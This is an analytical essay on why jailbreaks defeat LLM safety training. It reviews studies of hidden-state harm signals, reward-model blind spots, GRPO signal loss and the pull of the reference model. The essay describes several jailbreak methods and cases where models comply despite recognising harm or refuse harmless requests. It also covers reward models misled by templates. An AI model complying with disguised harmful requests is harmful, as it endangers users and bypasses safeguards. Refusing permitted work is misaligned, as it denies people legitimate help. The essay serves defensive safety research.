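A policy might answer a disguised request because it doesn't detect the harm. It might also detect the harm and answer anyway. That would be a more striking failure, because the policy had the information it needed to refuse, but training had not connected that information to its behaviour.

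Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The researchers compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token after it, just before the answer begins.

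At the end of the request, the model's hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer had hidden states similar to those of harmful requests it refused. Just before the answer, the hidden states grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the harmful requests it answered now resembled harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the end of the request, but resembled refused harmful requests just before the answer.

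Grouping alone does not show that the model uses the information, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the hidden states. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and computed a refusal direction in a similar way from the later position. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to represent a judgement about harm, and the refusal direction something closer to a tendency to decline.

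They then took prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks and checked whether the hidden state at the end of the request still fell on the harmful side:

| Model | Optimised string added | Persuasive rewording | Ready-made template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The first column is the clearest evidence for the policy view. Almost every time, the model complied although its hidden state still marked the request as harmful. But in Llama 2, persuasive rewording moved more than half of the successful prompts to the harmless side, so it changed whether the model recognised the harm as well as how it responded. The policy view therefore fits some jailbreaks but not all.

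These measurements concern the request, before the model has written anything. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence about what happens during the answer. In chat models, a marker opens the assistant's turn. Inserting that marker partway through an answer produces a hidden state that separates harmful from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. Hidden states at the ordinary words of the answer give a much weaker signal. This fits the finding about shallow training, because information about harm builds up as the model writes, but the model does not normally act on it.

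### Training a model to check its answers

If a model can recognize harmful requests but doesn't use that recognition when it responds, training it to do so should reduce jailbreaks. Two groups have tried this. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to summarize the answer they would give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then write the reply, which is all the user sees. The rationale is that a disguise can hide the intent of a request, but the harm is usually plain in the answer.

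Their training set had about 80,000 examples. The main judge was Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for labeling prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Across plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, it labeled 50.1% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's answers as safe, and 90.5% after training. Fine-tuning on a larger set of safe answers without the checking step reached 71.7%. Two other judges also rated the checking model well above both other models.

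On a scale where 1 is completely safe, another judge gave the draft summaries an average of 0.79, while final answers from models trained this way averaged about 0.95. For plain harmful requests, the drafts scored only 0.62. The model often planned a harmful answer and then declined to give it. However, it had been trained to do this, with harmful drafts based on the output of a model without safety training, so the scores do not show how much harm it recognised before that training.

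When Cao and colleagues cut the training set to 500 examples, the model performed about as well as with the full set, which suggests that it already had much of the ability before this training. They also trained a model on the same requests to reason about the request without drafting an answer. It scored 90.0% on two kinds of jailbreak, against 93.3% for the version that drafted an answer first. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning about safety at all, and only a little from seeing a draft answer.

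Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, ran a purer test, because their training included no examples of refusing a request. Three open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, each produced several answers to safety-related prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote an assessment of each answer, ending in a verdict of safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained the models to write such assessments, using about 6,000 examples, and compared them with models trained to imitate safe answers.

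After this training, the largest model gave harmful answers to 6.8% of prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, down from 44.4%. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, so Fortress, another collection, is a fairer test. The table also gives each model's F1 score, which measures how well it could classify answers as safe or unsafe. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores between 60 and 64.

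| Model | Extra training | Harmful answers on Fortress | F1 score at checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 39.0% | 48.4 |
| 7B | Imitating safe answers | 33.2% | 32.2 |
| 7B | Checking its own answers | 22.6% | 85.9 |
| 8B | None | 51.2% | 71.6 |
| 8B | Imitating safe answers | 26.2% | 59.3 |
| 8B | Checking its own answers | 18.6% | 89.0 |
| 14B | None | 52.6% | 71.1 |
| 14B | Imitating safe answers | 28.2% | 53.9 |
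| 14B | Checking its own answers | 19.2% | 89.3 |

All three models were safer on unfamiliar prompts after learning to check answers than after learning to imitate safe answers. This is hard to explain unless some of what a model learns about judging answers carries over to writing them. The result suggests that better policy training can fix some of the failures that ordinary safety training leaves in the policy.

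The last column, however, is evidence against the claim that models already recognise the harm they produce. Before the extra training, the 7B model did worse than guessing, and the other two were only moderately better. Imitation made the models' answers safer but made them worse at checking. Verification training may therefore have taught these models to recognise harm, rather than teaching them to act on recognition they already had.

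This doesn't flatly contradict the hidden-state results, which came from a signal inside the model. Zhang and colleagues asked for a verdict in words, and a model may hold information that it does not report accurately. The models also differed, since the reasoning models had little initial safety training. In another comparison, GPT-4o looked for signs that a model had examined the safety of its own answer while thinking. Before verification training, the model did so for 16.0% of jailbreak prompts, and all of those answers were safe. After training, it did so for 50.4%, and 99.2% of those answers were safe. The original model seems to have had the ability to check its answers but rarely used it, although it may just have checked itself on the easier prompts.

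### What the reward model recognised

All of this evidence is about the policy, but the policy view also claims that the reward signal was correct. The reward comes from a separate model, which may miss harm that the policy recognizes. If the reward model had a blind spot and scored a harmful answer above a refusal, a policy that learned this faithfully would answer the request even if its hidden states marked it as harmful. We would therefore expect a policy to recognize harmful requests and still comply with them whether it had learned a faulty signal or failed to generalize from a correct one.

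An outside model may not recognise everything that the policy recognises. Zhao and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the same successful jailbreak prompts. It flagged 17.8% of the persuasive rewordings that had worked against Qwen2, while Qwen2's own hidden states flagged 75.0%. It flagged none of those that had worked against Llama 2, while Llama 2's hidden states flagged 41.6%.

Cao and colleagues provide a closer parallel to a reward model, because they gave Llama Guard 3 answers as well as prompts. As a judge, it was given each answer with the original plain request. As a filter, it was given the answer with the disguised prompt, because a filter in real use wouldn't have the plain request. For one set of disguised prompts, the judge rated 35.1% of the original Llama model's answers safe. Filtering raised that only to 46.3%, so the filter caught about a sixth of the answers that the judge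 rated unsafe. When prompts nested the request in layers of fiction, the filter caught about 95%. How well the classifier detected harmful answers depended heavily on which version of the prompt accompanied them and on the kind of disguise.

In ordinary training, the reward model receives the same prompt as the policy, including any disguise. If it behaves like this filter, it will miss harmful answers that it would penalise after a plain request. When Cao and colleagues later used Llama Guard 3 as the reward in reinforcement learning, they avoided this problem by giving it the plain request instead. Training raised the share of safe answers from Qwen2.5 7B from 26.5% to 100% on a kind of attack that was absent from the training set, according to a classifier not used in training. A policy can therefore generalize to at least some new attacks when it has a reliable reward signal and broad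 training coverage. Where ordinary models fail, their training may have lacked one of these.

Zhang and colleagues report an apparent generalization failure. They trained the original 14B model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from the safety classifier Qwen3Guard. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, but an attack aimed at the model's written reasoning still succeeded 96% of the time. When training started from the model that had learned to check answers, the attack's success rate fell to 62%. But the researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether these answers were harmful and do not report how Qwen3Guard would have scored them, so a blind spot in the reward remains possible.

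An investigator with access to the training could settle such a case in three steps:

1. Take the harmful answer and a refusal, and score both with the reward model that trained the policy, using the disguised prompt. A positive margin is the evidence that the policy view currently lacks.
2. Score both again with the plain request. If the margin is positive here but was negative before, the reward model can recognise the harm but the disguise hides it.
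3. If the margin was positive in step 1, search the policy's training prompts for similar disguises. Their presence would point to a generalization failure in the strict sense, and their absence to a gap in training coverage.

Looking for a harmfulness direction inside the reward model would not replace the first step, because training uses only the reward model's final score. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, so a similar direction may well exist in them. But a reward model could represent harm internally without lowering the score, much as a policy can represent it without refusing.

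## The view that the two-way split leaves out other causes in training

The reward view and the policy view each put the fault in one of the two models. But a jailbreak can also work when the reward model ranks the harmful answer below a refusal and the policy has learned everything its training could teach it. The training procedure that connects the two models can fail to turn correct scores into refusals in at least three ways. Developers may never have run the reward model on prompts like the jailbreak. The algorithm may have made no update in response to a correct penalty. Or the reference model may favour the harmful answer so strongly that the penalty doesn't outweigh it.

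Most of the research behind this view is about optimisation in general, and many of the experiments involve mathematics or ordinary chat. The mechanisms are fairly easy to demonstrate in theory, but it is much less clear how many jailbreaks they explain.

### Prompts that the reward model never scored

A reward model affects a policy only through the answers it scores during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to answers that the current policy samples for prompts in its training set.

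In the version of the cinema assistant example where the reward model ranks the refusal above the spoiler story, the engineers may have trained the policy only on plain questions about endings. If so, nobody computed those two scores until after the jailbreak, so the reward model's correct ranking had no effect on training.

Even careful developers can leave disguised requests out of the policy's training, because the reward model and the policy usually learn from separate prompt sets. A company could pay labelers to compare answers to thousands of disguised requests and get a reward model that scores such answers accurately. The policy would gain little from this unless disguised requests were also in its own prompt set.

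Developers rarely publish their training prompts, so the evidence that missing coverage causes jailbreaks is mostly indirect. For example, Claude v1.3 resisted role-play prompts, and Wei and colleagues linked this to signs that Anthropic had trained it on them.

A good objection to treating missing coverage as a separate cause is that almost every prompt users send is absent from the training set, yet chat models handle most of them sensibly. A gap in coverage therefore produces a jailbreak only if the policy's good behaviour also fails to generalize to the missing prompts. Blaming the gap makes sense when developers already know about a disguise, since they could easily have added examples of it. But if an attacker keeps inventing new disguises, no list of prompts will ever be complete, and the limit on generalization seems the more useful explanation.

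The coverage of answers also matters. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons that included none of the policy's own answers. It correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from a public dataset, but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. An investigator checking whether the reward signal was correct should therefore test it on the policy's own answers. If the policy never writes a refusal to some kind of prompt, the reward model never scores one.

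### Penalties that teach the policy nothing

Many reasoning models learn through an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a jailbreak prompt is in the training set, the policy answers it four times, and every answer is harmful. The reward model correctly gives each one −5. The average is also −5, so all four advantages are zero. (Developers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The only training signal left on that prompt is the KL penalty, if there is one, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

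Some invented scores for four answers show how much depends on the comparison within the group:

| Answers and rewards | Advantages | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four harmful, all −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Four harmful, all +5 (a blind spot) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Four harmful: −5.2, −5.1, −4.9, −4.8 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 | Two harmful answers become more likely |
| Three harmful at −5, one refusal at +1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | The refusal becomes more likely |

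In the top two rows, a correct reward model and a badly mistaken one have exactly the same effect. Exact ties are common when a rule or a judge gives one of a few fixed scores, and much rarer when a reward model gives finely graded ones. The third row suggests that fine grading doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm scales up tiny differences between harmful answers into full-sized advantages. The policy then learns to give the least bad of those answers, and is still not trained to refuse.

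*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves that a prompt contributes no gradient when the model always fails on it. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), prompts without a single correct sample also give no gradient under several algorithms related to GRPO, including REINFORCE and RLOO, because every reward equals the baseline. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction, so harmful answers can still count as worse than expected until the prediction adjusts.

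The training signal weakens well before it reaches zero. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that when rewards take only two values, the average size of the advantage in GRPO is greatest when half the answers succeed. For large groups, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is here the share of refusals. It equals 1 when p is a half and about 0.2 when p is 1%. In small groups, the signal depends more on chance. A policy that refuses 1% of the time will produce no refusals in about 96% of groups of four.

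Razin and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require ties. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. As a prompt's reward variance shrinks, so does its gradient, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the average variance across the training prompts, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of ten. In a simplified setting where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly.

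They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with seven different reward signals. A strong public reward model stood in for human judgement as the "true" reward. One signal was a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together, giving it an accuracy of 100% and a reward variance of 0.111. Five other reward models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly, but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the signals, the gain in true reward after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

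Seven signals are too few to make the exact correlations reliable, and the prompts were ordinary chat requests. Less accurate reward models also tend to do worse eventually, as the policy learns to exploit their errors. The argument still applies to jailbreaks. If a policy refuses a prompt with probability p and the reward margin is m, the reward variance is p(1 − p)m². With a margin of 6, a policy that refuses half the time has a variance of 9. A policy that refuses once in 1,000 attempts has a variance of 0.036, which is 250 times smaller, although the reward model is equally accurate in both cases. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

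They note that language models are rarely near-deterministic, but the signal can vanish even when a policy's answers vary in wording. A policy can write a thousand different harmful answers to a prompt, and if they all score about the same, the reward variance is still close to zero.

Direct evidence from safety training is limited. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, that many difficult prompts might always produce unsafe answers and so give the model nothing to learn from. They used GRPO to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, safer, training on 1,000 prompts, 800 of them harmful, and sampling eight answers to each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, well within the margin of error. The training did alter the model, since its score on a mathematics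 test fell from 93.0% to 88.0%.

This result fits the lost-signal account but does not establish it. Latif and colleagues had already tried to prevent the problem by adding a safety instruction to the training prompts, which was meant to produce more refusals. They removed it for the test. They don't report how many groups had identical rewards. Since the model was unsafe only about 15% of the time to begin with, ties may have come more often from groups in which every answer was safe than from groups in which every answer was unsafe. An alternative method that used only 30 training prompts did reduce the unsafe share, to 9.9%, but it differed in training data and computing budget as well as in algorithm.

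Developers can make the problem worse by dropping such prompts from training. *COPO* (2025), a paper on reasoning tasks, describes how the DAPO algorithm filters out any prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and argues that this wastes much of the data, especially for small models. *DeShortcut-Align* uses its proof to justify the same kind of omission in safety training. This saves computation, but the prompts on which a model always fails include its most reliable jailbreaks. Those prompts already gave no training signal, and dropping them means that training no longer covers them at all.

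The alternative is to train on good answers from another source. For reasoning tasks, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explores adding samples that the current policy did not produce. For safety, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) attaches the opening of a harmful answer to a harmful prompt and trains the model to refuse from that point, much like the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used. The policy can learn from imitating a written refusal even if it would never have produced a refusal itself.

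### The pull of the reference model

A jailbreak can still work even if training included the exact prompt, sampled plenty of refusals and reached its optimum. The optimum only divides the reference model's odds of a harmful response by exp(margin / β), and those odds may be very high to begin with.

Suppose the margin is 5β, so that training divides the odds of complying by about 148. If a user asks plainly and the reference model is 10 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the trained policy will refuse about 15 times for every time it complies. Now suppose a disguise raises the reference odds to 10,000 to 1, perhaps because the prompt looks like the start of a story and stories rarely continue with a refusal. The margin is still 5β, but the trained policy's odds are now about 67 to 1 in favour of complying.

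The fault in this example is in the objective, which weighs a preference for safety against closeness to a model that would nearly always comply. The reward model has no blind spot here, because the margin is positive. The policy also does exactly what the objective specifies, so this is not a generalization failure in the strict sense.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. At reference odds of 10,000 to 1, the margin has to be about 9.2β to break even. The cinema example's margin of 2.5 is too small when β is 0.5, which gives the 67 to 1 odds above. Under the ideal policy, the odds favour refusal by about 2 to 1 when β is 0.25, and by millions to one when β is 0.1. So under perfect optimisation, the reference model's influence can explain a jailbreak only if β is fairly high or the margin is small. Small margins are plausible on disguised prompts, given how much reward models' confidence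 fell in Zang and colleagues' tests when the wording changed.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) designed a fix based on this mechanism. They argue that fine-tuning on example answers doesn't remove a model's harmful answers, and that the KL penalty then preserves them in the final policy. They also prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain assumptions, including that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible.

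Their method, E-RLHF, changes only the KL penalty. For a harmful prompt x, the training compares the policy's answers with what the reference model would say to a safer prompt x_s. In their tests, x_s was the original prompt with a sentence in front asking for a response that followed community guidelines and ethical standards. The reward still depends on the original prompt. The ideal policy becomes

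π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x_s) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

If the added sentence cuts the reference model's odds of harm from 10:1 to 1:1, the ideal policy's odds of harm also fall tenfold, with no change to the reward or β.

Su and colleagues tested the idea only in a DPO version, E-DPO. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out the harmful prompts in a public preference dataset and added the safe sentence only to those. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests, averaged across ten kinds of attack and the plain request, and a helpfulness score out of 10.

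| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

The gain is moderate, and more than a third of the attempts on HarmBench still succeeded. It also depends on the wording of the safe sentence. Su and colleagues tried four sentences, and the main result comes from the best one. The weakest was no better than standard DPO on HarmBench (41.9%) and slightly worse on AdvBench (29.0%). The gains were smaller with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters: from 40.7% to 39.0% on HarmBench and from 27.0% to 23.7% on AdvBench. Putting the best sentence in front of every prompt, including harmless ones, made the model less safe than standard DPO.

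These results suggest that the reference model contributes to jailbreaks, but they don't isolate its effect on jailbreak prompts. The safe sentence changed the target for harmful requests in the preference data, while the attacks came after training and used other prompts, so any benefit had to generalize from those requests to the attacks. One could equally describe E-DPO as a stricter form of safety training, since the policy has to move further from harmful answers to reach a low loss. A more direct test would put jailbreaks in the training set, keep the reward model fixed, and vary only β or the reference prompt.

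### How far real training falls short of the ideal

The formula assumes perfect optimisation. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how close real policies come to it. They took pairs of answers from common preference datasets and checked whether each policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. These figures describe only the policies, so they don't measure whether the reward models ranked the pairs correctly.

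For one dataset, Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that ideal training would have reached starting from each model's own reference model. This accuracy depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of values. The two left-hand columns adjust for answer length, because longer texts have lower probabilities and people often prefer longer answers.

| Model | Actual, length-adjusted | Ideal, length-adjusted | Actual, unadjusted | Ideal, unadjusted |
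|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

On ordinary preference pairs, then, the objective would usually have produced the right ranking, and most of the shortfall came from training that stopped far short of the ideal. Chen and colleagues studied this more closely by training three models with DPO. In the run they describe in most detail, by the time validation loss was lowest, which is where developers would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already right.

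They explain this with a threshold that the loss on a pair must reach before the policy ranks the pair correctly. The loss on every pair is about 0.69 at the start of DPO training. If the reference model favours the worse answer by 10,000 to 1, the threshold is 0.34 with β at 0.1, or 0.01 with β at 0.5. The average loss can fall substantially while pairs like this stay in the wrong order.

These pairs came from the training set, so a policy that still ranks them wrongly has failed to learn the ranking rather than failed to generalize from it. This makes it more plausible that the few attacks that succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat in Xie and colleagues' tests worked because fine-tuning had not moved the odds far enough.

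These accuracies do not imply that 40% of harmful requests succeed, because the pairs were mostly about general quality and a policy may give neither answer in a pair. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They found that it rose with the quality of a model's own answers early in training, but later kept rising while that quality fell.

More recent work supports the view that real training departs from the formula, though it doesn't repeat the measurement. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained base models from eight families on safety preferences. DPO made the models much harder to attack, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. It also lowered the probability of the preferred answers, an effect called likelihood displacement. Comparing two fixed answers can't show where the lost probability went, so a model might rank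 the pairs in a dataset poorly and still refuse harmful requests.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied β in a series of runs with Llama 3.1. According to the formula, lowering β should let the policy move steadily further from the reference model. But changing β did not predictably limit how far DPO moved the policy, and its output quality collapsed at a β of 0.01. The calculation that gave odds of 67 to 1 therefore shows what the objective permits but is a poor guide to what a particular DPO run will do.

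### Whether the label matters

Defenders of the two-way split can correctly reply that missing coverage and lost signals are generalization failures in the loose sense, which covers any harmful answer that the reward model would have penalised. That definition would also include the pull of the reference model, although it seems odd to say that a policy failed to generalize when it matched its objective perfectly.

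The reply saves the two-way split as a way of sorting cases, but the broad label doesn't tell developers what to change. A fix for one of these faults can be useless against another:

| Cause | What the training records would show | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | No prompts like the jailbreak | Adding such prompts | More training on the old prompts |
| Lost signal | Similar prompts, with only harmful answers sampled | Written refusals, or a temporary safety instruction | More prompts that get only harmful answers |
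| Pull of the reference model | Refusals sampled and rewarded, but too small a margin for the reference odds | A lower β or a safer reference model | More training on the same objective |
| Strict generalization failure | Refusals learned on similar prompts, but not given on this one | A wider range of prompts | More copies of the disguises it already refuses |

Finding similar disguises among the policy's training prompts is not enough to establish a strict generalization failure. If the policy answered all of those prompts harmfully throughout training, it never learned a refusal that could have carried over. An investigator also needs the sampled answers and their scores from the training run, and a list of any prompts the developers filtered out.

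## What a low reward score on a jailbreak output proves

The most direct test of the policy view is to run the reward model on a harmful answer from a successful jailbreak. A low score does not by itself prove that the policy, rather than the reward model, caused the failure.

A low score can rule out a blind spot for that answer only if a safe answer to the same prompt scores higher. Both scores must also be the total reward used in training, and must come from the same version of the reward model, given the same kind of input. Even then, the policy may not be at fault, because the score doesn't show what happened during training.

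### A safe answer to compare with

Comparison data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a score of −3 could be the best or the worst that any answer to that prompt would get. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the prompt by running six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the rest. In human ratings, the share from differences between prompts was about zero.

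Long prompts could mislead an investigator by lowering the reward scores of the answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts by length, all 17 reward models gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human raters saw no clear difference. Jailbreak prompts are often long, so a harmful answer may score low partly because of its prompt, which could lower the score of a refusal just as much.

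Some safety models are meant to have a fixed zero that separates safe answers from unsafe ones, but it isn't always reliable. *Safe RLHF*, a training method from 2023, uses a cost model in which a positive score means unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of safe answers that this model scored as unsafe. One, a reply to a novelist, said that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It got a cost of 0.80. The other, a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government information, got 0.70. A harmful answer with a cost of 0.75 would count as unsafe on this scale, but it would still rank as safer than the locksmith answer.

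Pandit and colleagues attribute the error to keyword sensitivity and to training on comparisons. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so training the model to rank one safe answer below another can outweigh the label that marks the lower-ranked answer as safe. The researchers chose these examples to promote their own cost model, so the examples don't show how common the error is.

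Other kinds of training give scores a more stable level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that a reward model trained by regression to predict ratings loses accuracy if all its scores for one prompt shift. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that labelers could also compare answers to different prompts, which would tie the score levels of those prompts together. But an investigator would still need a safe answer for comparison, because the policy learns from differences between the answers it could give.

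The best answers to compare are ones the policy produces. A reward model might score a short, polite refusal above the harmful answer but a preachy one below it. If the policy only produces preachy refusals, training on that prompt favours the harmful answer. An investigator who wrote a polite refusal for the test would miss this.

In ARES, Liang and colleagues have a separate model write a harmful answer and a safe answer for each attack prompt. The reward model scores that pair, not the policy's own answer. ARES records a policy vulnerability when the policy answers harmfully and the reward model gives the prepared harmful answer a low score. The policy's own answer might have scored higher, so some of these cases could be reward model blind spots.

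A single pair of answers is also weak evidence about a class of answers. If an investigator samples 30 harmful answers to the same jailbreak and all of them score below the policy's typical refusal, then probably less than 10% of harmful answers to that jailbreak would score above it.

### The total that training used

Training often combines several scores, and a low score on one of them may not survive the combination. Suppose a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, with these invented values:

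| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The refusal's safety score is 3 points higher than the harmful answer's, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means about a 95% chance that a labeler judging safety would prefer the refusal. But the harmful answer's total score is 2 points higher, so training would favour it. An investigator who ran only the safety model would miss this.

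OpenAI has published a reward with this additive form. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) start with a reward model trained only for helpfulness, on comparisons that include no requests for unsafe content. To its score they add a weighted sum of features, such as the probability, estimated by another language model, that an answer refuses or sounds judgmental. They fit the weights so that the total ranks answers correctly, and they evaluate the total. Scoring a jailbreak with only the helpfulness model could lead to the opposite mistake, because it might show a blind spot that the added features correct.

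The weights can determine which answer scores higher. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports tests of a reward equal to helpfulness minus ν times cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. If cost is the negative of the safety score in the table above, the refusal scores higher only when ν is greater than 5/3. The three lowest weights would favour the harmful answer and the four highest the refusal, with no change to either model.

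The main method in *Safe RLHF* adjusts the weight during training, so an investigator needs its value at that point in training. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight, but their penalty applies only when the policy's average cost is above a threshold. While the average stays below it, even a very harmful answer adds no penalty.

In some systems, training may not have applied the safety score to the prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes training that scores answers to harmful prompts for safety, but scores answers to harmless and ambiguous prompts with GRM, a general preference reward model. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses separate formulas for harmful and benign prompts. For benign prompts, a fully helpful answer earns 1 and a full refusal earns 0. If someone mislabeled a disguised harmful request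 as benign, this formula would reward the harmful answer and give the refusal nothing. The safety model might still give the harmful answer a low score afterwards, but training would not have used that score. The investigator therefore needs each prompt's training label.

A different way of combining scores removes part of the problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reward that gives truly unsafe content zero, however helpful it is. Under that rule, the harmful answer in the table could not win if its safety score were zero. A partly unsafe answer may still beat a refusal. If the reward multiplies the two scores, as the description suggests, an answer with safety 0.3 and helpfulness 1 gets 0.3, while a curt refusal with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.2 gets 0.2.

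A reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness has no separate component scores to add up, but a specialised safety model is a poor substitute for it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that models trained on both goals did not consistently match models trained on one. A safety model may therefore give a low score to an answer that the mixed model would have scored highly.

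### The same input

A typical reward model takes the prompt and the answer as one sequence, with special markers between them, and computes the score from its hidden state at the last marker, as Zang and colleagues describe. Anything in the prompt can affect that hidden state, so disguising the request can change the score of the same answer.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on ten leading reward models in *reWordBench*. They took safety items from RewardBench, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and placed the request inside one of four jailbreak templates from a public collection. They counted how often each model still preferred the refusal, which random guessing would pick 50% of the time.

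| Reward model | Plain request | Range over four templates |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 92% | 89–98% |
| GRM 3B | 91% | 89–96% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 91% | 87–95% |
| QRM 8B | 82% | 75–97% |
| GRM 8B | 89% | 39–58% |
| InternLM2 20B | 87% | 32–88% |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B | 91% | 8–67% |

The three models not shown stayed at 75% or above. These results are the best available evidence on whether disguises create blind spots, and the answer depends heavily on the reward model. Neither a model's accuracy on plain requests nor its size predicted whether it would fail. Under one template, the Self-taught evaluator preferred the harmful answer 92% of the time. It seems to have followed the template's instructions when judging the answers, since confusion alone would have left it near 50%.

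For several of these models, scoring an answer with the plain request would be badly misleading. GRM 8B preferred the refusal in 89% of cases when given the plain request, so an investigator might conclude that the policy was at fault. With the template included, the same reward model would often have favoured the harmful answer. Scoring with the plain request can also understate a reward model's performance, since QRM 8B preferred the refusal more often with one template (97%) than with the plain request (82%).

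The test is a limited guide to real jailbreaks. The templates were public and fairly old, so some reward models may have been trained on them. The harmful answers were also written for the plain requests, whereas a policy jailbroken by a template usually answers in the format the template specifies. A reward model might score that answer higher.

Removing the disguise can also lower the harmful answer's score for a reason unrelated to harm. If the engineers at the cinema chain score the spoiler story as an answer to the plain question about the ending, it loses points for giving away the film, but it may also lose points because nobody asked for a story. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved ordinary answers to related prompts that asked for something else, and for five reward models the average score fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Because the refusal fits both prompts, this mismatch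 would widen its margin over the story and make the reward model look better at recognising harm than it is.

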